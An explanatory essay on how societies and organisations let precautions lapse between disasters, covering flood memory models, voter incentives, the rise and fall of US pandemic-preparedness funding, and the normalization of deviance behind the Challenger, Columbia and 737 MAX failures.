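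The cause of this pattern is less clear. Heights rose even more in the comparison area outside the Vltava region than within it, which is odd if direct experience of the floods caused the rise. The share of new settlements inside mapped flood zones also did not differ significantly before and after floods. The second generation may have remembered the flood but decided that the river was worth the risk, because people needed water every day and a safe site perhaps once in a century. Safe land also ran short as the population grew.

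Even if memory faded within two generations, the protection lasted longer, because a village on high ground stays there after everyone who saw the flood has died.

### How much vigilance is left when the next disaster comes?

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled a community that grows beside a river and can respond to floods by moving away or building levees. One variable represents the community's memory of flooding, which jumps after a flood and then decays. Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, used a similar model to examine how memory interacts with a community's willingness to take risks and its trust in protective measures.

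Models of this kind can reproduce the "levee effect", which Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015) discuss in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*. In this version of the preparedness paradox, levees speed up forgetting by keeping out the small floods that would have refreshed people's memory. More people then build behind the levees, so a flood large enough to overtop them does more damage.

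A much simpler model shows how badly fading vigilance fits a rare danger. Suppose vigilance returns to its full level at every disaster and then decays at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that after $T$ years a fraction $e^{-\lambda T}$ remains. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ per year. The average fraction left when the next one arrives is

$$\int_0^\infty r e^{-rT}\, e^{-\lambda T}\, dT = \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

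If vigilance halves every five years, $\lambda = (\ln 2)/5 \approx 0.139$. If disasters come once every 50 years on average, $r = 0.02$. Then $r/(r+\lambda) = 0.02/0.159$, or about 13%.

| Vigilance halves every | Disaster every 10 years on average | Every 50 years | Every 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 years | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| 10 years | 59% | 22% | 13% |
| 25 years | 78% | 42% | 27% |

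How well prepared people are for the next disaster depends only on the ratio between the time they take to lose half their vigilance and the time between disasters. People who lose half their vigilance in five years and face a disaster every ten are as well prepared as people who lose half in 25 years and face one every 50.

The 13% average also overstates how much vigilance is typically left when a disaster strikes, because the few disasters that come soon after the last one raise the average. Half of the gaps between disasters are longer than about 35 years, and by then less than 1% of the original vigilance is left.

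A five-year half-life is a round number that roughly fits insurance, but the model leaves out a lot. Most importantly, it treats vigilance as one thing that can fade to nothing, when laws, agencies and buildings last much longer than worry does. If half of a society's protection halves every five years and the other half every 50, the average left at the next disaster is about 36%. Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving representation of collective memory in socio-hydrological models*, also object to modelling memory as a single simple decay. They surveyed 683 people on a floodplain in Ningxia, China, and found that memory fades through two channels.

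The model also leaves out disasters elsewhere, which can renew vigilance, as Gallagher found among television viewers. It assumes that every disaster fully restores vigilance, though most American households seem not to have reacted to a flood at all. It keeps the level of danger constant, so it can't represent precautions that make disasters rarer, or a period without disasters that is real evidence of lower risk. It also describes how a population forgets, and firms forget differently.

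### What voters reward

A government could pay for protection when households forget the risk, if voters rewarded it for doing so. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters do, using county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The president's party gained votes where federal disaster relief increased. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

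Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Statistical uncertainty alone means the long-run figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, and further spending may prevent less damage per dollar if the best projects have already been done. Even the low end would justify more than the $195 million a year that the federal government was spending on preparedness, compared with about $3 billion on relief.

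Forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the main reason voters don't reward preparedness spending. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so voters weren't just responding to the most recent spending. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief grants for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness spending is also for shared purposes, which may be why voters don't reward it.

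Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked people to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election. A governor who raised spending on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who raised spending on relief, even though respondents had read that the money came from higher taxes and cuts elsewhere.

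The two results are compatible because the survey told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news and rarely hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues suspect that this lack of information explains why preparedness wins so few votes, but Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage to test this. If the explanation is right, politicians currently have little to gain from preparedness, but publicity could change that without a change in voters' values. Politicians may not try to publicize it, because research cited by Gilens and colleagues found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

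Survey respondents can support a measure without committing to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them in general elections between 1990 and 2022, about the usual rate for such referendums. Some of these votes came soon after a disaster. California's experts were calling the Central Valley's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control.

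In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, so the real fall was smaller than it looks. As COVID-19 receded, national support for spending more on prevention also fell, by 6.6 points between the 2021 survey and its repeat in 2023, while support for spending more on relief fell by 3 points. Most people in the second survey still wanted prevention to come first.

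## What happened to pandemic-preparedness money after each scare?

Each big disease scare since 2001 has brought the United States a burst of emergency money, most of which was gone a few years later. The yearly grants meant to keep health departments and hospitals ready between emergencies have changed more slowly. They peaked soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, shrank for about a decade and rose slightly after COVID-19. Adjusted for inflation, the grants to states are now worth less than half what they were in 2003.

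### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, which set aside $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes the brief surge of spending that followed. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and arranged to work around the clock.

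The surge also produced two grant programmes that still exist. One, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), pays state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies, and the other pays hospitals to do the same. Under their first agreements, in 2002, the health department programme distributed about $918 million and the hospital programme about $125 million, as the congressional watchdog GAO reported in *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs*. The hospital programme grew to $515 million in fiscal year 2003, which began in October 2002.

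| | State grants | Hospital programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | about $940 million | $515 million |
| 2020 | $675 million | $275.5 million |
| 2026 | $735 million | $307 million |
| Change, 2003–2026 | −22% | −40% |
| Change after inflation | about −55% | about −66% |

The inflation adjustment uses the rise in consumer prices from 2003 to 2025, about 75%, so it slightly understates the loss. The first figure for the states is an estimate. Trust for America's Health, a group that campaigns for public health funding, calculated in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2020) that the grants, at $695 million for 2021, had fallen by 26% since 2003. The earlier hospital figures come from *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*. Only $240 million of the hospital programme's 2026 budget goes to its main grants.

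Preparedness funding for the states probably reached its low point in the early 2010s. *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management Increase the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Emergency Planning and Response?* reports that CDC preparedness money for health departments fell by more than 38% between 2005 and 2012. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports a 40% fall from a 2006 peak, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same money. In 2020 the grants were only about 28% below their 2003 level, which suggests that they had partly recovered.

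Preparedness didn't fall along with funding. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2013) found that from 2007 to 2011, the share of participating hospitals with plans for evacuating or sheltering patients rose from about 80% to 88%, and the average time health departments took to assemble an emergency team fell from 35 minutes to 31. Equipment and plans last for a while after the grant that paid for them ends, and a new programme pays its start-up costs only once, so some of the early decline in funding may have been sensible.

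It is hard to say how much, because nobody has measured preparedness consistently. In those same five years, the number of measures the CDC used for its grants varied from five to 30. More than a decade later, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the federal health department still did not collect information on whether states could do the 15 things it considers necessary in an emergency, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. The CDC and the agency in charge of hospital grants had stopped managing the two programmes jointly after 2018, and by the time of GAO's review they relied on informal monthly meetings.

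### Bird flu, swine flu, Ebola and Zika

SARS killed nobody in the United States and had little visible effect on these grants. According to a table the CDC published in *Public Health Preparedness*, Alabama's grant fell from $15.6 million in 2003, the year of the outbreak, to $12.9 million in 2004. It was back up to $14.8 million in 2006, amid alarm over H5N1 bird flu, then fell to $13.0 million in 2007. Alaska's grant followed the same pattern.

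The bird flu scare led Congress to provide about $6 billion in emergency money, mostly for vaccines and antiviral drugs. It also led to lasting funding for pandemic flu, with $308 million still listed two decades later in the operating plan of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2026). ASPR is the part of the federal health department that stockpiles emergency medicines and runs the hospital grants.

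Later emergencies followed a similar pattern of large one-time sums. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) gives the amounts that the CDC received or handed out:

| Emergency | One-time money through the CDC |
|---|---|
| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | $2.0 billion |
| Ebola, 2014–2015 | $1.8 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $0.4 billion |
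| COVID-19, from 2020 | more than $65 billion |

The COVID-19 money equals almost 90 years of state grants at their current level, but little of the money in the table was meant to last. For example, states and cities received $145 million of the Ebola money through their preparedness programme, as a supplement to be spent on Ebola.

None of the first three emergencies permanently increased the hospital programme's budget. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) describes consistent reductions from 2003 to 2018, a period that includes swine flu, Ebola and Zika. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* argues that one-time payments of this kind produce a short spike in resilience, after which hospitals lose many of the gains.

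One lasting result was a reserve fund for outbreaks, which Congress created at the CDC in 2018. In all three emergencies, the health department could not draw on the main federal disaster fund and had to wait for Congress to vote new money. There was already a Public Health Emergency Fund, but Congress had not paid into it for many years, and it now holds $56,508. The CDC reserve held $541 million in March 2026, and later responses to Ebola, mpox and COVID-19 have drawn on it. Much of its funding still came in a panic, with two emergency laws in early 2020 adding $600 million. Its regular funding is now $25 million a year.

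Offices created after a scare have been hard to keep. After the West African Ebola epidemic, President Barack Obama set up a global health security unit in the National Security Council in 2015. The Trump administration largely disbanded it in 2018, according to *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*. Tim Morrison, who led the team that absorbed it, later disputed this, saying the work had continued in a merged office. Either way, the White House had no separate pandemic team when COVID-19 arrived, less than five years after the unit opened.

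### What COVID-19 left behind

The CDC's core budget covers its ordinary work, excluding emergency funding and programmes such as buying vaccines for children. From 2011 to 2021, it stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion. Congress raised it by 9% in 2022 and 11% in 2023, and it has stayed at about $9.2 billion since, so the pandemic seems to have led to a lasting increase.

Inflation offset nearly all of the core budget's growth after 2021. Percentages published by the Congressional Research Service imply a core budget of about $7.6 billion in 2021, which makes the 2026 budget about 21% larger, but consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025 alone. State preparedness grants grew by only 9% between 2020 and 2026, while prices had already risen by about 24% by 2025, so the grants buy roughly an eighth less than they did when the pandemic began.

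In 2023, the CDC awarded $653 million in state preparedness grants and $4.9 billion in COVID-19 emergency grants. A health department that hired people with the emergency grants temporarily looked much stronger than its regular budget could sustain.

Congress tried to build something longer-lasting with part of the pandemic money. Under the Public Health Infrastructure Grant, the CDC expects to award $5 billion over five years to 107 state and local health departments to hire staff and replace old data systems. But salaries are a permanent cost, and most of the grant comes from a one-time payment in a 2021 law. The grant period ends on 30 November 2027. Even if Congress still remembers the pandemic well, departments that haven't found another source of money by then may have to let the new staff go.

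In response to the pandemic, Congress also passed a law in December 2022 establishing the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House, which opened in 2023. Abolishing the office would take another law, so it could not disappear in a reorganisation as Obama's unit had, but by mid-2025 it had hardly any staff.

### Cuts since January 2025

In March 2025, the Trump administration's health department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in COVID-era funding managed by the CDC, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. According to *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman 2026), the largest part, about $8.9 billion, supported disease surveillance and laboratories that also did routine work. Courts blocked the terminations in the states that sued. Across all CDC grants, the Congressional Research Service later counted 444 terminations as of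 13 May 2026, with $5.78 billion still unspent.

For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the CDC's budget by about half. It also wanted to end the hospital grants, which it called "wasteful and unfocused", and leave preparedness to states and cities. Officials in Republican-led Texas and Democratic California told reporters that their states relied on the money, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund 'wasteful.'* (2025). Texas had received more than $20 million that year, and its health department thought the state probably couldn't replace it quickly.

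Congress rejected most of the cuts. The budget that Trump signed on 3 February 2026 kept appropriations for the CDC at about $9.2 billion and for the state preparedness grants at $735 million, the same amount as in 2023 and 2025. The hospital programme gained $2 million.

The workforce shrank anyway. The CDC lost about 3,600 people, or 28% of its staff, between autumn 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). ASPR lost 81% of its staff in the year to late 2025, according to a New York Times report cited by Healthbeat. States were supposed to get their 2025 hospital grants in July, but most of the money did not arrive until late September. Late grants and the loss of federal advisers can disrupt a state's preparedness exercises as much as a smaller budget can.

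Congress seems to have noticed the gap between money and capacity, and the 2026 law includes modest protections. The health department must keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, though the law sets no number. The department must also give Congress 60 days' notice before moving CDC programmes elsewhere and three days' notice before ending a grant.

ASPR's 2026 budget also shows that spending on research and medical products is easier to defend than spending on operations. Funds for research and for buying medical products, including stockpiles and Project BioShield, rose by $73 million, while funds for operations and preparedness fell by $15 million. The firms that make these products have a direct interest in the funds that rose.

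The administration requested $5.5 billion for the CDC for 2027, another large cut. Some of the reduction came from moving programmes to other agencies. On a comparable basis, the cut was about 18%.

### International money

International donors gave about $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of all health aid, according to an analysis in Think Global Health by researchers at the University of Washington. That averages about $200 million a year. After COVID-19, a panel convened for the G20 group of large economies recommended an extra $15 billion a year, more than 70 times that average.

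Donors again spent far more on response than on preparedness. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they spent $91.6 billion on health support for COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023, mostly on responding to it. That is 14 times what they had spent on preparedness over more than three decades beforehand. The paper puts the cost of adequate preparedness at about $10 billion a year.

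The fate of the World Bank's funds is more informative than a 32-year total, which can't show how preparedness aid rose and fell between scares. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, the emergency fund that lost most of its early donors. It was partly an insurance scheme. In 2017 the Bank sold bonds to investors, who earned a high rate of interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions.

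When Ebola struck eastern Congo in 2018, the World Bank's pandemic insurance paid nothing because its conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country, though a smaller cash fund in the same facility did pay. COVID-19 met the conditions, and about $196 million went to poor countries in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread worldwide. The Bank did not renew the scheme. Fan and colleagues point out that insurance can in principle encourage prevention by offering lower premiums to countries that prepare. Poor countries had no such incentive under this scheme because donors paid the premiums.

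Its successor, the Pandemic Fund, which the Bank has hosted since 2022, instead pays for laboratories, surveillance and health workers before an outbreak. In February 2026 it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026), from the news site Health Policy Watch. Without adjusting for inflation, that round equals about two and a half years of preparedness aid at the earlier average, though the projects will take several years to spend it. It is a twentieth of the $10 billion that Fan and colleagues think is needed each year. COVID-19 has raised the minimum level of international funding, but that level is still low and depends on donors giving again each time the fund needs money.

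Countries have also tried to bind themselves by treaty. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex, and in October 2026 Health Policy Watch described it as stalled. The United States is not part of the talks because it left the WHO in January 2026.

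### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The largest outbreak to test pandemic preparedness since COVID-19 began in eastern Congo in the spring of 2026. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola strain, and there is no licensed vaccine or treatment for it. The WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August. By 2 December there were 12,550, with 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Among Ebola outbreaks, only the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger.

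Lack of money is only one reason that responders have failed to stop the outbreak. Fighting has made much of the area dangerous, and some communities fear the response teams. Health workers have been following up about 80% of patients' known contacts, short of the 95% target. The WHO lists a lack of resources among the causes, along with poor transport and phone networks. Uganda, where conditions were better, contained its own outbreak and declared it over in July after 20 cases.

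There is little sign so far of a lasting surge of money, although an epidemic of this size would have brought a surge by now if the cycle of panic and neglect were regular. *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) reported in the summer that the WHO and Africa's public health agency had asked for $518 million for a continental response plan. The appeal is for emergency money, and it is less than a third of what Congress gave the CDC alone for Ebola in December 2014. The American budget for 2026 and the Pandemic Fund's latest awards both date from February, before the epidemic began, so neither can be a response to it.

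The 2014 epidemic frightened Americans partly because a few patients were diagnosed or treated in the United States. The current epidemic has stayed in Central and East Africa, so people in rich countries have had less reason to imagine an outbreak at home. It may still change minds. At the World Health Summit in Berlin in October, a session on preventing pandemics filled the room, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, asked what it would have taken to prevent the epidemic. Higher annual preparedness budgets in 2027 and 2028, after the emergency appeals have closed, would be evidence of a real reversal.

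### How much of this is forgetting?

Most of the fall in spending after COVID-19 happened because temporary emergency funds ran out, as Congress had always intended. States don't need mass testing sites once the emergency is over, so closing them isn't a sign of complacency. Almost any government would look complacent a few years after a pandemic if judged by total spending. The annual grants are a better measure because they are meant to keep people ready between emergencies.

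Austerity was one cause of the long decline in those grants. Automatic spending cuts across the federal government made 2013 the lowest year for the CDC's core budget between 2011 and 2026. That year, 27% of local health departments reported a smaller budget than the year before, according to *Adapting to the Changing Climate*. Local health departments lost more than 55,000 positions between 2008 and 2017. But the hospital programme began to shrink after 2003, years before the financial crisis, so austerity can't fully explain the decline.

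Inflation reduced the value of the state grants more than any cut did. If the grants had stayed at their 2003 level in dollars, they would still have lost about 43% of their value by 2025, compared with the 55% they actually lost. This happens when Congress approves roughly the same amount each year, as it usually does for a programme that gets little attention, even if nobody has forgotten the danger or decided that it has passed. This fits the neglect in "panic and neglect" quite well, though inattention describes it better than forgetting.

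The cuts of 2025 look different from earlier ones. They came abruptly with a change of president, five years after a pandemic that every adult remembered, whereas cuts caused by fading memory should come gradually and while little is going wrong. The country was having its worst flu season since 2017–18 and its most measles cases since 1991, and in January it had recorded its first human death from H5N1. The administration was also shrinking the federal workforce in general, so the cuts were only partly about pandemics.

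Partisan backlash explains some of it, but the split was not strictly along party lines. A Congress with Republican majorities in both houses kept the money, and Republican-led states defended the hospital grants. Distrust from lockdowns and vaccine mandates may have made the CDC an easier target, but budget figures can't separate the effect of this distrust from a general wish for smaller government, or from the view that states should pay for their own preparedness. On this evidence, a scare can weaken later precautions if people resent how the government handled it. That would be a different problem from forgetting, and reminding people of the pandemic could make it worse.

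None of these explanations settles whether the cuts were complacent, since that depends on the evidence about the danger. A 2021 study cited by Health Policy Watch estimated that the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 was about 2% a year and could double in the coming decades. If that is roughly right, the danger did not shrink while the state grants lost half their value. Start-up costs would then justify the cuts only if they made up a larger share of sensible spending than seems likely, given that the grants paid for laboratories and salaries, which need continuing funding.

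## How do organisations come to treat warning signs as normal?

An organisation can get used to a warning sign while its staff are still studying it. They find a reason why the problem is tolerable, nothing bad happens, and they assume it is tolerable when they make the next decision. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this acceptance of departures from a safety standard the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

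### What the seals had to do

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed every joint between segments. At ignition, gas pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts, with the secondary ring behind it as a backup. A layer of putty was meant to keep heat away from the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rubber at all.

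In 1977, a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, so the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol didn't think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, thought leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed, and one of them warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981 with the same basic joint.

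### How the limit moved

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted erosion, with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 15th, January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Accepted the risk |
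| 17th, April 1985 | One primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) considers the first acceptance, in 1981, the critical decision, which later ones built on. The engineers thought they had found the cause and fixed it, and the next flight came back undamaged.

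In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Shuttle rules required a backup, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers kept assuming that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

The original standard allowed no erosion. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. This margin of about 5% became the argument for flying with erosion.

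The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum. It happened in a joint at the booster's nozzle, where the latest analysis had predicted no more than 0.070 inches. Managers concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that a pre-launch leak test had missed the fault because the test pressure was too low, so they raised the test pressure.

But higher test pressure could blow holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. After NASA doubled the pressure for the nozzle joints in 1983, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. After the second increase, it reached 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes, but they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

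### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, objected that such a limit might delay the launch until April.

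Thiokol's team left the call for about half an hour to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. On the evening before the launch, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove, because five of the six joints between booster segments held the next day. An engineer who predicted that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them. If people have to prove that a disaster will happen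 before anyone acts, they will almost always lose the argument about a danger that is only fairly likely.

Thiokol did have better evidence than it used. That night's discussion compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link to temperature. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

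$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%$$

This overstates the case a little, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. The evidence is still much stronger than what the engineers presented, and Vaughan notes that some of their hurried charts contradicted the limit they proposed.

### Why nobody stopped the flights

Production pressure affected which problems got a full investigation. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by persuading Congress that it would essentially pay for itself, and had based its budget on a launch rate it never reached. Managers halted flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but would not delay the schedule to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

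Past success kept the O-rings in that ambiguous group. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how the pattern of evidence misled the engineers. Sometimes a clean flight followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. At other times the damage seemed to result from a fluke, such as the exceptional cold in Florida in January 1985. Later that year, damage was so common that people took it as a sign that the seals were behaving as expected. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

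Information also got lost on its way to senior managers. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold was cut to a single page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. Mulloy's superiors in the shuttle programme didn't know about the launch constraint. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the commission he had made the request "Because I was asked to do it". Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in Challenger's final review.

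The division of work and the chain of command can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody is trying to conceal it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Reviewers at each level relied on the engineering analysis they received from the level below, so a long series of reviews mostly repeated the original judgment.

Independent oversight was weak too. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20, according to the Presidential Commission. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality control reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring Marshall and the other project offices to report trends in safety problems to the shuttle's programme manager. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative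 to the call on 27 January.

### Did managers knowingly gamble?

All this can look like a gamble by people who knew the odds. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, notes that the commission concluded managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Sociologists use the term "amoral calculator" for someone who weighs the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and then breaks it.

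Vaughan reached a different conclusion after studying the commission's archives, which included more than 9,000 pages of interviews. The engineers had analysed the damage, taken their findings through every required review and recorded why they thought it was safe to fly. They believed they had done everything possible because they had followed the rules. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that the managers had not argued for a launch they knew was risky. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable flying in conditions the shuttle had already been through.

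There is some evidence against her view. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill people. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" The commission also found that Marshall did not pass on the launch constraint as NASA's rules required. Confusion may explain this, because the reporting rules were scattered across many documents and people disagreed about which applied.

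Vaughan's account seems to explain the years up to early 1985 better than the last few months. By then several people knew that they didn't understand the joint, and the company had started looking for a new design, but the flights continued.

Punishing rule-breakers may deter people from knowingly taking risks, but it does little to stop people who follow the rules from reaching the wrong answer. Vaughan says that complacency, by which she means a careless attitude, doesn't explain NASA's decisions. NASA relaxed its precautions further than the evidence justified even though its engineers were working hard on the problem.

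### Columbia, 17 years later

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The design didn't allow for this, but engineers had found foam damage on the heat-shield tiles since the first flight in 1981. In a chapter published by NASA (2006), Vaughan explains that the agency had always expected to replace some tiles after each mission, so it treated foam as a maintenance problem from the beginning. Before Columbia's last flight, there was no series of memos raising concerns about foam, as there had been about the O-rings.

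Columbia spent 16 days in space after the foam strike. Engineers asked for satellite photographs of the damage, but managers refused, in some cases because the requests hadn't gone through the proper channels and in others because taking the pictures might delay a later launch. Once again, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and without the photographs they had little evidence.

After Challenger, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, began tracking trends in problems and gave engineers a place in the higher-level reviews. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each NASA centre kept its own safety staff, who were funded by the activities they checked.

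Funding rose after the accident and then fell, and NASA cut safety staff again. The cuts looked more reasonable as successful flights accumulated. This is the cycle of panic and neglect inside a single agency, though Vaughan thinks it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from forgetting and how much from budgets set by the White House and Congress.

The official board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked for the board and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so this conclusion is not an independent test of her theory. But NASA's long record of accepting foam strikes doesn't depend on her interpretation.

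The 22 shuttle flights after Columbia passed without a major incident, according to Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard*. That is weak evidence that the second round of reforms worked, since the shuttle had also flown safely 24 times before Challenger.

### When the regulator delegates

The people who checked safety at NASA worked for NASA. Aviation has a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the company's 737 MAX airliner on the FAA's behalf. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) use this case in an argument about AI companies.

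Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on an old design and added software called MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and at each step someone judged the change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed. Some FAA engineers had objected to how the aircraft was being certified, but their managers overruled them, according to a congressional investigation.

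Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently. As with Challenger, a good record became a reason for less scrutiny. But MCAS itself had no such record, because the first MAX crashed less than two years after airlines began flying the model. There was no long series of damaged but safe flights to get used to, as there had been with the shuttle.

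The case is also a weaker fit for Vaughan's picture of well-meaning rule-followers. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Some accidents probably involve both honest drift and deliberate concealment, and weak oversight makes both harder to catch.

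### Drifting towards the edge

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can become less safe without anyone explaining away a warning sign. He pictured its work as taking place inside three boundaries, which mark where it goes bankrupt, where its staff have more work than they can bear, and where accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, so together they move the organisation away from the two boundaries they can feel and towards the accident boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

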